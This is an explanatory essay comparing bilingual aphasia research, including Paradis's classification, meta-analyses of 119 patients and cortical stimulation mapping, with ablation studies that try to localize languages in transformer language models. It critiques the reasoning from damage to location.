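# What bilingual aphasia research says about localizing languages in neural networks

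## Aphasia, ablation and the argument from damage to location

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, and it can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. Neurologists have long used it to study how the brain handles language, by relating what a patient can no longer do to where the damage lies. Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, now reason similarly. They disable part of a model, find that it does badly on Chinese text but still handles English, and conclude that the part contained the model's Chinese. The closest human parallel is a bilingual person whose two languages are unequally impaired after brain damage, and neurologists have argued since the nineteenth century about what such cases prove.

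Stroke is the leading cause of aphasia. A clot blocks an artery in the brain, or an artery leaks or bursts, and the tissue beyond it stops receiving oxygen. After five minutes, the metabolism of the nerve cells fails and the tissue dies, according to Romero-Castillo, Rivas-Fernández and colleagues (2025) in *Relationship Between Brain Lesions in Patients with Post-Stroke Aphasia and Their Performance*. This leaves an area of damage called a lesion. Most lesions that cause aphasia lie around the deep groove on the side of the brain, where a single vessel, the middle cerebral artery, supplies the blood. About one in three stroke survivors has aphasia, according to *Aphasia*, an overview from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD).

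People with aphasia lose different abilities. A person with Broca's aphasia speaks in short, effortful phrases and may say "Walk dog" to mean "I will take the dog for a walk". A person with Wernicke's aphasia speaks fluently but makes little sense, may invent words (one of NIDCD's examples begins "You know that smoodle pinkered"), and has trouble understanding others.

Both names come from early attempts to infer a location from a deficit. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a dead patient, Leborgne, who could say little except the syllable "tan" and a few oaths. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and, according to *Jackson's Parrot*, an essay on aphasia and literature, inferred that this was the seat of "the faculty of articulated language". Carl Wernicke's school, as summarized in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, explicitly claimed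 that the brain stores "motor images" of words in Broca's area and "sound images" further back, in the left temporal lobe. In *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson accepted that damage to one region of the left hemisphere destroys speech, but held that locating this damage and locating speech "are two different things".

Two patients with aphasia are hard to compare because they differ in age, health, lesion size and location, and time since the stroke. Comparing two languages within one bilingual patient removes most of these differences, since the same lesion affected both languages at the same time. If the patient's French is afterwards much worse than her Arabic, neither her age nor the size of the lesion can explain the gap without some further difference between the languages. The damage may impair both languages equally,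 impair one more than the other, or spare one. Russell-Meill, Marte and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia*, treat these patterns as evidence on the old question of whether a bilingual person's two vocabularies form one system or two separate networks. In this literature, L1 means the first-acquired language, L2 means a later-learned one, and premorbid means before the damage.

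### What a language model consists of

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes component by component. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

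Each layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward block. An attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block handles each token separately and consists of artificial neurons, often thousands. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a fixed function to get its activation, and adds to the output a fixed pattern of numbers scaled by that activation.

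Heads and feed-forward blocks do not replace a token's vector. They add to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, and after layer $\ell$ it is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \Delta^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector and $\Delta^{(k)}$ is everything that the heads and the feed-forward block of layer $k$ added. At the end the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream is the only channel through which components in different layers affect one another, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out as a formal proposition. So if an experimenter takes away one term of the sum, every later component receives a different input from the one it would have had.

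All these operations depend on weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model on text in many languages, and the model uses a single set of weights for all of them. English usually dominates the training text, and *Neural FOXP2* (2026) attributes models' tendency to fall back on English to this imbalance. Developers don't assign neurons to languages, so any neurons that matter mainly for Hindi came to do so during training. Researchers call these language-specific neurons and have several competing methods for finding them.

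The usual measure of how well a model handles a language is perplexity. For a test text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

### What it means to ablate a component

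To ablate a component is to disable it deliberately by setting its weights or its output to zero or another fixed value. A component can be a weight, a neuron, a head, a layer or any set of these. The least invasive method leaves the weights unchanged. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sets only the activations of chosen neurons to zero while the model runs. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the output of a head or a feed-forward block by a gate set to one or zero. With the gate at zero, the component adds nothing to the residual stream, but its weights still contain everything learned in training.

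Other experimenters zero the weights themselves. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed a random quarter, half, three quarters or all of one weight matrix at a time in five models of about a billion weights each. They did this 2,528 times across matrices and layers, and scored the resulting text for symptoms that clinicians look for in aphasia. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the bilingual case. The experimenters identified weights in a multilingual model that mattered mainly for one of three languages, zeroed them, and used perplexity to check that the damage was selective.

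Ablating part of a network is in several ways a better experiment than a stroke. The experimenter chooses exactly what to remove, can measure performance beforehand, and can put the part back and try another. A neurologist studying a stroke can do none of this. But in both cases, researchers infer where a function is located from what fails after the damage.

### The argument in five premises

Authors seldom spell that step out. Let C be a set of components (or a brain region) and X a language. Going from "the system fails at X without C" to "C stores X" requires something like the following.

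1. Selectivity: removing C harms X more than it harms other languages, on a fair measure.
2. Separateness: such selective harm shows that X depends on parts that the other languages do not need.
3. Loss: when the system fails at X, its knowledge of X is gone and not merely blocked.
4. Attribution: C itself is what mattered, and not something correlated or redundant with it.
5. Locality: the rest of the system works as it did before, so the deficit shows what C contributed.

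Therefore, C stores X. Call this the localization claim.

The first premise depends on what "fair" means. Suppose an ablation raises a model's perplexity on English from 10 to 20 and on Hindi from 30 to 60. The increase is 30 points for Hindi and only 10 for English, but perplexity has doubled in both. Whether the damage counts as selective therefore depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases. Clinicians have a worse version of this problem. A patient whose L2 was poor before a stroke will score badly in it afterwards even if the stroke did it no special harm. Russell-Meill and colleagues point out that objective records of premorbid ability rarely exist, so clinicians mostly rely on patients' own recollections of how well they used each language.

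Even if the harm is selective, the second premise can still fail, because two languages may use the same machinery but need different amounts of it. A language that a model learned from little text might deteriorate first when any shared part weakens.

The third premise concerns the difference between whether knowledge is still stored in a system and whether the system can access it. Jackson's speechless patients could not say, repeat or write "Gold is yellow", but they readily understood it when someone else said it. Jackson inferred that "processes for words" must survive in them, and placed these in the undamaged right hemisphere. He may be wrong about the location, but his inference that the processes survived is more convincing, because a patient with no trace of the words left could hardly have understood the sentence.

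Attributing a symptom to a damaged location can fail in different ways in the two fields. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the affected artery supplied, but damage to only a small part of that tissue may have caused the symptom. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, call this part of the lesion critical and the rest incidental. Damage to the incidental part also correlates with the symptom when the two parts tend to be damaged together, and a single patient doesn't provide enough evidence to tell them apart. An ablation has precise boundaries, which reduces this problem, but redundancy can still hide a component's role. If several components can each support a function, removing one has little visible effect. Roll and colleagues found that disabling a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model produced no detectable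 symptoms, while disabling several layers at once did. The single-layer result therefore doesn't show that each of those layers had been doing nothing.

The fifth premise, locality, is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Romero-Castillo and colleagues stress that a stroke alters how regions far from the lesion function, because it cuts connections that those regions relied on. Part of the deficit may therefore come from tissue that looks intact on a scan. Ablation in transformers raises a similar problem, since the later layers receive a residual stream with something missing. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that ablation can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training, so they treat their results as a stress test rather than a description of what each component normally does.

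An experiment of this kind tests only the first of the five premises. The other four are assumptions about how the system works, and even a striking selective deficit does not support them on its own.

### Necessary, exclusive, storing

The localization claim, that C stores the knowledge of X, is also easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that C is necessary for performance in X, meaning that without C, the system does X badly or not at all. The other is that C is exclusive to X, meaning that the system uses C for nothing else. None of the three claims entails either of the others.

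A museum audio guide, for example, might have a button for each language and play recordings from a memory card. If the Spanish button breaks, visitors can no longer hear the Spanish commentary, but the English commentary still plays. Four of the five premises hold: the harm is selective, Spanish depends on a part that English does not need, the broken button is the only cause, and the rest of the device works normally. The third premise fails because the Spanish recordings were never in the button and are still on the card.

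Lesion studies bear most directly on whether a brain region is necessary for a function. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, see the method's advantage over ordinary brain scanning as its ability to identify regions a function needs, not merely regions that are active during it. But a patient may recover once the surviving circuits have adapted, which makes it unclear whether the damaged region was necessary. Seghier and Price find the word "necessary" troublesome and prefer "critical", by which they mean only that damage to the region affects processing and may produce symptoms at some point.

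In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) count a neuron in a language model as specific to a language only if disabling it harms the model's performance in that language. When they disabled the neurons relevant to one language, performance fell most in that language and was largely but not completely preserved in the others. They describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive", meaning that the model needs them for that language but also uses them for others. This description leaves open whether the language is stored in those neurons.

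Showing where a capability is stored takes a different sort of evidence. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though the capability does not reside mainly in its own weights. They take a base model and a version trained further to improve at some task, copy a single component's weights from the trained version into the base model, and measure how much of an internal state associated with the task returns. In their experiments, the components most likely to store the capability were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on. The task was following instructions, not speaking a language, and they traced only a difference between two versions of a model, not everything the model knew. Still, this kind of test measures what a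 component's weights can supply, which ablation alone does not.

The distinction matters because people use localization claims to decide which parts of a model to edit, remove or monitor. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers work that adapts a model to a language by retraining only the language-specific neurons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen weights, which developers can then set to zero. In an ordinary model, nobody has chosen where the knowledge will be stored. A developer who deletes a part that only gave access to dangerous knowledge may leave the knowledge itself in place, and someone else could reach it another way.

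## Parallel, differential and selective loss in bilingual patients

Clinicians who test a bilingual patient after a stroke want to know whether the damage harmed one language more than the other. The selectivity premise requires such unequal harm. Most of the clinicians' terms come from Michel Paradis, a neurolinguist at McGill University, who proposed the first structured classification of these cases in 1977. Some of its six patterns describe how badly each language is impaired and others describe the order in which the languages return, so one patient can show more than one pattern.

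The table defines the patterns and gives figures from Paradis's later review of 132 cases published between 1990 and 1999. The figures and most of the definitions follow *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?* (Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues, 2019). The definition of the antagonistic pattern follows *Acquired Language Disorders in Bilinguals* (Cargnelutti, Tomasino and Fabbro).

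| Pattern | What happens | Cases in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | All languages suffer similarly and return at the same rate | 81 (61%) |
| Differential | The languages suffer to different degrees, relative to how well the patient knew each before | 24 (18%) |
| Blended | The patient systematically mixes features of the languages | 12 (9%) |
| Selective | The patient does not regain one or more of the languages | 9 (7%) |
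| Successive | One language starts to return only after another has recovered as far as it will | 6 (5%) |
| Antagonistic | One language gets worse as another improves | none |

Examples of parallel impairment are easy to find, although they make less interesting case reports. Cargnelutti and colleagues mention a group of patients who had lived in Britain for many years and whose English suffered about as much as their first language. One of their differential cases is a woman whose second language survived better than her first. She had learned it at school, studied it at university and then taught it for 18 years.

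Clear cases of selective loss are rare. A few people with epilepsy temporarily lost one language after a seizure and kept the other. The lost language was L1 in some and L2 in others. These cases fit the definition used by Cargnelutti and colleagues, in which one language is impaired and the other is spared, but not Paradis's, because the lost language came back.

A speaker of Farsi, German and English showed the successive pattern, with her English returning only after the other two had fully recovered. Before that, her Farsi and German had alternated, with only one available at a time. Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2020), in *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*, describe a more famous antagonistic case, a nun known as A.D. who could speak only one of her two languages spontaneously on one day and only the other on the next. Another patient, in *Bilingual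 Aphasia and subcortical-cortical lesions* (2001), had trouble with her mother tongue after a stroke in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. When the damage later spread to the cortex, her mother tongue improved dramatically and her second language deteriorated. This reversal resembles A.D.'s, but here the lesion had changed between the two observations.

The nearest well-described case to the blended pattern is S.J., who spoke Italian and Friulian, a language of north-eastern Italy. According to Sajid and colleagues, S.J. could still process clauses in both languages but could not help switching into Friulian, even with people who spoke only Italian. The match is imperfect because S.J. switched between languages more than he mixed their features.

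### Ribot's rule and Pitres's rule

In the late nineteenth century, two French writers tried to predict which language would survive. Théodule Ribot held that older memories resist brain damage better than recent ones, which later writers took to mean that the first language should be best preserved. In 1895, Albert Pitres expected patients to recover the language most familiar to them at the time of the injury, regardless of when they had learned it.

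The two rules make the same prediction for many people, because their first language is also their most familiar. The predictions differ for someone who grew up speaking Turkish, moved to Germany at 20 and at 60 does nearly everything in German. If she develops aphasia, Ribot's rule predicts that her Turkish will be better, while Pitres's predicts that her German will be. Only data from patients like her can distinguish between the rules, and studies include few of them. The analysis by Kuzmina and colleagues included 94 patients whose proficiency before aphasia was on record, and only four of them had been better in L2 than in L1.

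Some patients follow neither rule. *Paradoxical recovery of L2 in a bilingual aphasic person* (2020) describes a woman who, after a head injury, had a limited ability to speak her first language, while a second language she had barely used resurfaced. Cargnelutti and colleagues report a similar case, a woman who lost her native Italian dialect and began speaking standard Italian, which she had learned at school and rarely spoken since. Paradis suggests an explanation for these cases in *What Bilingual Aphasia Tells Us About Language Processing in the Unilingual Brain*. People acquire a native language without attending to its rules, but they learn a school language partly as conscious knowledge, which relies on a different memory system. A patient who has lost access to her unconscious competence in both languages might still get by on conscious knowledge, and she would have more of it in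 the language she studied. This explanation fits the woman who learned Italian at school better than the woman in the 2020 case, who was illiterate and so is unlikely to have studied her second language formally.

Martin Albert and Loraine Obler reviewed 108 cases in 1978 and, according to Kuzmina and colleagues' summary, also found no dominant pattern favouring either rule.

### How common is parallel loss?

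Paradis's 61% is probably the best-known figure in the field, but it mostly reflects two groups of patients and shouldn't be read as the chance that a bilingual patient will lose both languages alike. Of the 132 cases, 99 came from two group studies, one of 50 speakers of Catalan and Spanish and the other of 49 speakers of Galician and Spanish. Both language pairs are closely related, and nearly all of these patients had learned both languages early and knew them about equally well, so they are the people whose two languages one would most expect to be impaired together. Since only 33 cases came from elsewhere, at least 48 of the 81 parallel cases must have come from these two groups.

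Kuzmina and colleagues list other weaknesses. The cases included tumours as well as strokes, the review did not systematically report which tests the original researchers had used, and it gave no explicit criterion for calling two impairments comparable. Another bias works in the opposite direction. According to Cargnelutti and colleagues, Paradis himself thought parallel impairment was underrepresented in the literature, probably because authors found it less worth reporting. Nobody knows how much either bias affects the figure.

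A group study avoids the second problem because it includes unremarkable patients too. Franco Fabbro tested 20 patients who spoke Friulian and Italian, had learned the second language between the ages of five and seven, and had used both regularly. Thirteen (65%) were comparably impaired in both languages, four did worse in L2, and three did worse in L1. The result appears to confirm Paradis's figure, but these were again early bilinguals with two related languages.

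Kuzmina and colleagues also object that Fabbro ran a separate significance test for each patient. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 such tests would produce one false positive on average if no patient had a real difference, and the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. One of the seven reported differences did not reach the threshold ($p = 0.07$).

The objection is correct, but chance alone would usually produce far fewer than six significant differences, so some of the gaps were probably real. The 13 "comparable" patients are a bigger concern, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that two scores are equal. This group will include anyone whose gap was too small for the test to detect.

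### A meta-analysis of 119 patients

Kuzmina and colleagues therefore asked how large the gap between a patient's languages is and what it varies with, instead of sorting patients into types. They collected 130 cases from 65 studies published between 2000 and 2018. Each patient had aphasia after a single stroke and had regularly used more than one language. They analysed 119 cases after excluding people who had learned both languages from birth and cases with very imprecise scores.

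Their measure was the risk ratio, a term from epidemiology. Here the "risk" is simply the proportion of test items a patient gets right:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\text{correct in L1} / \text{items in L1}}{\text{correct in L2} / \text{items in L2}}$$

A patient who names 22 of 40 pictures in L1 and 20 of 40 in L2 scores 0.55 and 0.50, which gives a risk ratio of 1.10. Her L1 score is 10% higher than her L2 score, although the difference is only five percentage points. A ratio of 1 means the scores are equal, and a ratio below 1 means the L2 score is higher.

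The average across all 119 patients was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.15). It was 1.00 for the 44 who had learned L2 before age seven and 1.16 for the 75 who had learned it later. The older reviews included many early bilinguals, so they gave a misleading impression of patients who learned L2 later.

An average of 1.00 doesn't mean that every early bilingual had parallel impairment, because ratios of 0.80 and 1.25 cancel out. Some ratios evidently did cancel out, since the early bilinguals who had used L2 more than L1 averaged 0.86, and the four who had been more proficient in L2 averaged 0.70. Individual results varied widely across the whole sample. In the most extreme case, the L1 score was 73% lower than the L2 score.

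Overall, the ratio varied with language use, roughly as Pitres would have expected. It was 1.19 for patients who had mostly used L1, 1.09 for those who had used both languages equally, and 0.95 for those who had mostly used L2, though this last ratio was not reliably different from 1. Among late learners alone, the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

Proficiency had a weaker effect. Kuzmina and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between patients who had been better in L1 and those who had been equally good in both languages. The two groups did differ in speech production, where the averages were 1.23 and 1.03. Late learners who had reportedly been equally proficient in both languages still scored somewhat higher in L1, with a ratio of 1.09. If those reports were accurate, the stroke harmed the later language more, as Ribot's rule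 predicts.

Similarity between the two languages made no detectable difference. Patients whose languages came from different families averaged 1.12, and the rest averaged 1.09. But language family is a crude measure of similarity, and the two-way version counts German and Spanish as similar. Kuzmina and colleagues say similarity may affect particular kinds of error without changing the overall balance between the languages.

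### The gap before the stroke

All of these ratios compare scores after the stroke, whereas the selectivity premise is about what the stroke changed. Suppose Anna and Ben each score 57 out of 100 in L1 and 48 in L2 after a stroke. Each has a risk ratio of 1.19. Before the stroke, Anna would have scored 95 in L1 and 80 in L2, while Ben would have scored 95 in both. Anna has kept 60% of her score in each language, so her impairment is parallel. Ben has kept 60% of his L1 score and only 51% of his L2 score, so his is differential. The quantity that separates them is

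$$\frac{\text{L1 after} / \text{L1 before}}{\text{L2 after} / \text{L2 before}}$$

which is 1.00 for Anna and 1.19 for Ben. The choice between relative and absolute loss matters here, as it did for perplexity. Counted in points, Anna lost 38 in L1 and 32 in L2, which would make her L1 the harder hit.

A meta-analysis of patients like Anna would find a solid advantage for L1 even though none of them had suffered selective harm. Kuzmina and colleagues recognize this, and leave open how much of the gap in late learners comes from unequal damage and how much from unequal mastery before the stroke. In their sample, 24 of the 57 late learners with a known proficiency history had been better in L1 before the stroke. The 1.16 figure is therefore good evidence of what a clinician will observe, but much weaker evidence that strokes do more harm to late-learned languages.

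Paradis's definitions already account for earlier proficiency, since differential impairment means a difference "relative to premorbid mastery". But none of the studies in the meta-analysis had a formal test from before the stroke. They mostly had self-ratings, sometimes supplemented by a relative's. Sajid and colleagues define parallel recovery by such ratings too, as performance in line with a patient's own ratings of earlier proficiency, so a mistaken rating can change a patient's category.

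Self-ratings are informative. In one study that Russell-Meill and colleagues cite, proficiency estimated from a questionnaire accounted for 33% of the variation in patients' word and meaning scores in L1 and 38% in L2. Other factors, including the stroke and errors in the ratings, account for the remaining two thirds or so. A comparison of seven common questionnaires found little overlap in content, and one participant ranked among the most bilingual on two of them and among the least on two others.

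Measurement error may also have biased the comparison between age of acquisition and proficiency. As Russell-Meill and colleagues point out, people can easily say when they began learning a language, because they remember starting school or emigrating. They have to judge how well they spoke it. A variable measured with a lot of error will look less important than it is, so some of proficiency's influence could appear as an effect of age.

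The languages a patient uses after the damage can also widen the gap. *Translanguaging in conversations for people with aphasia living in Greater Johannesburg* (2025) studied seven multilingual patients, most of whom said they had restricted themselves to one or two languages since their strokes. *The influence of bilingualism on the assessment and treatment* (2025) describes L.R., who had spoken Italian from birth and English from age four and who developed a degenerative form of aphasia. His naming and reading were worse in English. He had spoken the two languages about equally well, but his literacy had always been stronger in Italian, which could explain part of the reading gap, and he had used English less since the symptoms began. Disuse is hard to rule out in a single patient, though it may not be a large factor in general, since the gap between languages in the meta-analysis did not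 grow with the months since the stroke.

### Making two tests equally hard

Even if we knew a patient's past perfectly, we couldn't fairly compare their languages if the English test were harder than the Spanish one. Translating a test doesn't make the two versions equally hard. For example, English speakers with aphasia often struggle with passive sentences, and researchers long attributed this to the complexity of the construction. But in Standard Indonesian, where passives are much more common, people with Broca's aphasia handle them about as well as active sentences, according to work cited in *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology* (Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik, 2026). A translated set of passives would therefore be a harder test in English than in Indonesian.

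Paradis and Gary Libben designed the Bilingual Aphasia Test, which Fabbro used, to deal with this problem. It now exists in more than 70 languages. The first part records the patient's language history, the second tests many skills in each language separately, and the third examines a specific pair of languages. The developers match items across versions in complexity and choose them to suit each culture, so corresponding items aren't always translations of each other.

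It is uncertain how well this works for most language pairs. Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik note that baseline scores from healthy speakers are unpublished for most languages, and that few studies have compared versions. Healthy bilinguals who took the short form in French and German averaged 95%. On the short Spanish-English form, however, healthy people's accuracy was below 70% on more than half of the items, often because they didn't know the words. A patient who fails one of these items may never have been able to answer it.

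Some studies test bilingual patients in only one language. Naccarato, Palacino and colleagues (2026), in *Early bilingualism as a protective factor against acute post-stroke aphasia*, followed 60 early bilinguals and 153 monolinguals in Trieste during the first week after a stroke. Language improved in 82% of the bilinguals and 54% of the monolinguals. The sample is large for the field, but the hospital scored everyone only in Italian, so the results can't show whether any patient's Slovenian or Croatian fared better or worse than their Italian.

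### From a pattern of loss to shared or separate tissue

Chen, Marte and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for an integrated bilingual language system from discourse tasks in aphasia*, spell out what a pattern of loss, once fairly established, implies about the brain, an inference that others often leave implicit. A lesion to tissue that both languages share should impair both in parallel, while a lesion to tissue specific to one language should impair only that language. The usual reason for studying patients instead of scanning healthy bilinguals, given in their 2025 preprint of the same study, is that a scan can't show which areas a language needs.

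Chen and colleagues recorded 13 Spanish-English bilinguals with mild or moderate aphasia, who retold Cinderella, described pictures and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, once in each language. Transcribers marked every error by type (sound, word form, sentence structure or meaning) and by the class of word affected. The researchers combined all the answers from a detailed questionnaire into one score to determine which language had been dominant.

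The patients made more errors in their non-dominant language, and those with more unequal earlier experience of the two languages also had more unequal aphasia scores ($r = 0.83$). But the kinds of error were much the same in both languages. Chen and colleagues represented each patient's errors in each language as a profile of 32 numbers, then used an algorithm to sort the 26 profiles into two groups. The groups did not correspond to dominance. A second algorithm, trained on correctly labelled profiles, identified the dominant language with 42% accuracy, where chance would be 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two languages rely on a single integrated system, in which the dominant language is more readily available.

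Distinguishing the amount of error from the kind of error is an advance because it partly avoids the baseline problem. Someone who spoke weaker English before a stroke will make more errors in English afterwards, but there is less reason to expect a wholly different mixture of errors. With only 13 patients, though, a difference in the mixture would have to be large to show up. The study also required at least 300 words from each patient in each language, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge probably excluded some people with large disparities between their languages. A patient who had lost one language completely could not have taken part, so the study could hardly have found selective loss in its purest form.

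Parallel and selective loss are both weaker evidence about localization than they first appear. Damage to shared tissue should produce parallel loss, but a large stroke could just as well produce it by destroying two separate areas that lie side by side. Chen and colleagues did not map the lesions, and for three of the patients the records didn't specify which side of the brain was damaged. They argue that the published cases of selective loss don't count against a shared system, because damage may disrupt such a system unevenly and years of use may have strengthened one language within it. That is plausible, but it means the second premise of the localization claim needs support from evidence other than the pattern of impairment.

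## Whether a bilingual brain has separate sites for each language

Brain surgeons have collected some of the best evidence on whether a bilingual's two languages depend on different tissue. When a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures lies near the language areas, surgeons often keep the patient awake for part of the operation. They disrupt small patches of the cortex, the brain's surface, with a weak electric current to learn which tissue to spare. In bilingual patients, the current sometimes stops speech in one language but not the other.

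### How surgeons map language

The patient is asleep while the surgeon opens the skull and awake for the language tests. To set the current, the surgeon may raise it until it stops the patient from counting aloud. The patient then names pictures while the surgeon touches one spot after another with a two-pronged electrode. *A Data-Based Approach for Selecting Pre- and Intra-Operative Language Mapping Tasks* gives the usual protocol: a current of 1.5 to 6 milliamps, contact for three seconds, and at least three trials per spot. A spot counts as a language site if the patient fails on at least about two thirds of the trials. The surgeon marks it with a small label and repeats the test in the other language. A site is single-language if the patient fails there in only one language, and shared if the patient fails in both.

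Belkhir (2026) states the inference that surgeons draw: if stimulation disrupts a task, they consider the region necessary for it.

Electrical stimulation during surgery comes closer than any other human evidence to ablating a component of a network. Unlike a stroke, it lasts seconds, affects less than a square centimetre, and lets the surgeon compare both languages in the same person before, during and after. It most closely resembles ablations that multiply a component's output by zero and leave its weights alone, because the patient can name the picture again once the current stops. But this quick recovery also shows that the word was never lost, so stimulation can't support the third premise of the localization claim. The match is also imperfect, because a current excites some nerve fibres and blocks others, whereas an experimenter can set a component's output to exactly zero.

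### The counts

George Ojemann and Harry Whitaker published the first two bilingual cases of brain stimulation mapping in 1978. Stimulation near the centre of each patient's language area disturbed naming in both languages, while stimulation further out, in the frontal and parietal lobes, disturbed it in only one.

Larger series followed, including those by Timothy Lucas and Lorenzo Bello. *Bilingual Patients* (Fernandez-Coello, Gil-Robles and Carreiras) and *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* (Martín-Fernández, Gabarrós and Fernandez-Coello, 2022) summarize both. *Cartographie cérébrale par électrostimulation directe* (Roux, Djidjeli and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest series in the table, from 15 years of operations in Toulouse.

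| Series | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, 2004 | 22, with epilepsy | Every patient had a single-language site; 8 had no shared site |
| Bello and colleagues, 2006 | 7, with tumours and three to five languages each | Only single-language sites |
| Roux and colleagues, 2014 | 40, mostly with tumours or malformed blood vessels | Naming: 91 shared sites, 30 single-language. Reading: 119 shared, 34 single-language |

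About three quarters of the naming sites in Toulouse were shared between languages, while Bello found no shared sites. His patients had all learned their additional languages late, and he mapped only the frontal lobe, but with seven patients it is hard to say which of these mattered.

The proportion of shared sites also depends on how researchers count them. Połczyńska and Bookheimer (2020), in *Factors Modifying the Amount of Neuroanatomical Overlap between Languages in Bilinguals*, cite a series of 13 multilingual patients in which 66% of sites were single-language and 34% were shared. Yet in *Age of language acquisition and cortical language organization in multilingual patients* (2016), which describes that series, most sites look shared: 55 of 97 sites for early-acquired languages overlapped with another language, as did 45 of 70 sites for late-acquired ones. The two results are compatible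 if the second count includes a site once for each language it affects. There would then be 67 single-language sites and about 34 shared ones, each serving three languages on average.

Połczyńska and Bookheimer reviewed 28 mapping studies with 207 patients and concluded that separate areas are "the rule rather than occasional findings". All 28 studies found at least one single-language site, and 23 also found shared ones. The conclusion is true of studies, but it doesn't tell us what proportion of sites are separate, because a study counts the same whether it found one single-language site or many.

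### What a few trials can establish

With only three trials per site, some single-language sites will be mistakes. Suppose that every site really serves both languages and that the current stops naming on any one trial with probability $p$. If two failures in three trials are enough, the site will pass the test in a given language with probability

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

It will look like a single-language site if it passes in one language and not in the other. As a share of all the sites detected, these false single-language sites make up

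$$\frac{2q(1-q)}{q^2 + 2q(1-q)} = \frac{2(1-q)}{2-q}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the share is only 5%. If $p$ is 0.75, it is 27%, slightly more than the 25% that Roux and colleagues found for naming. A brain with no single-language sites could therefore produce about the same result if the current failed to work one time in four. Roux and colleagues repeated the tests several times at each spot, which makes false single-language sites rarer. The same error could explain Ojemann and Whitaker's pattern, because if the current has a weaker effect at the edge of a language area, false single-language sites will be most common there.

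If stimulation disturbed only one language by chance, the sites where this happened should be scattered among the shared sites, but in the most careful recent cases they weren't. *Transient selective aphasia in highly proficient bilinguals triggered by electrical stimulation* (Quiñones, Gisbert-Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) reports stimulation mapping in two patients who had learned both Basque and Spanish by the age of three and had full scores in each. In one patient, stimulating the back of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the temporal lobe, disturbed only the second language. In the other, stimulating the front of the same ridge disturbed only the first language. Stimulating the ridge below, the middle temporal gyrus, disturbed both languages in both patients. This pattern looks more like an anatomical difference than chance, but the evidence comes from two people and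 216 naming trials.

The surgeon may also fail to return the electrode to the same position when testing the second language. Hernández, Gasa-Roqué and colleagues, in *Language-specific regions in the supplementary motor area*, note that single-language sites may lie only a few millimetres from shared ones. Grant, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term stability of language with remapping in patients with medically refractory epilepsy*, studied 22 patients who had been mapped twice, typically about eight years apart. The naming sites from the two operations lay a median of 0.6 cm apart, and in two patients no later site was within 1.5 cm of an earlier one. Some of that gap must come from real change over the years, and labels on the cortex make placement more accurate within a single operation. Still, a single pass with a hand-held electrode is not enough to establish differences of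 a few millimetres between two languages.

Unequal proficiency is a less convincing explanation. A weak disturbance might stop the harder language and leave the easier one intact, even if both used the same tissue. Roux and colleagues reduced this risk by testing only people who could name at least 95% of 80 pictures in both languages. If difficulty were the main cause, most single-language sites should affect L2. But Połczyńska and Bookheimer found that L1-only sites outnumbered L2-only sites in the four studies that compared them in early bilinguals, and in 11 of the 16 late bilinguals with relevant data.

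The patients' illnesses are harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a slow-growing tumour can displace language functions into neighbouring tissue or even the other hemisphere, and it might displace one language further than the other. Quiñones and colleagues chose patients with small lesions that had not infiltrated the surrounding tissue, and described their brains as "neurotypical". That description is slightly too strong, since one patient had drug-resistant epilepsy, but displacement by a growing tumour is unlikely to explain their findings.

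### Holding words or helping to produce them

To name a picture, a person has to recognize the object, find the word, assemble its sounds and articulate them. An electrical current that disrupts any of these steps can stop the person from answering. If a patient can't say *chien* during stimulation but can still point to the dog on hearing the word, the brain does not store the word only at that site. But 24 of the 28 studies in Połczyńska and Bookheimer's review relied wholly or partly on naming objects.

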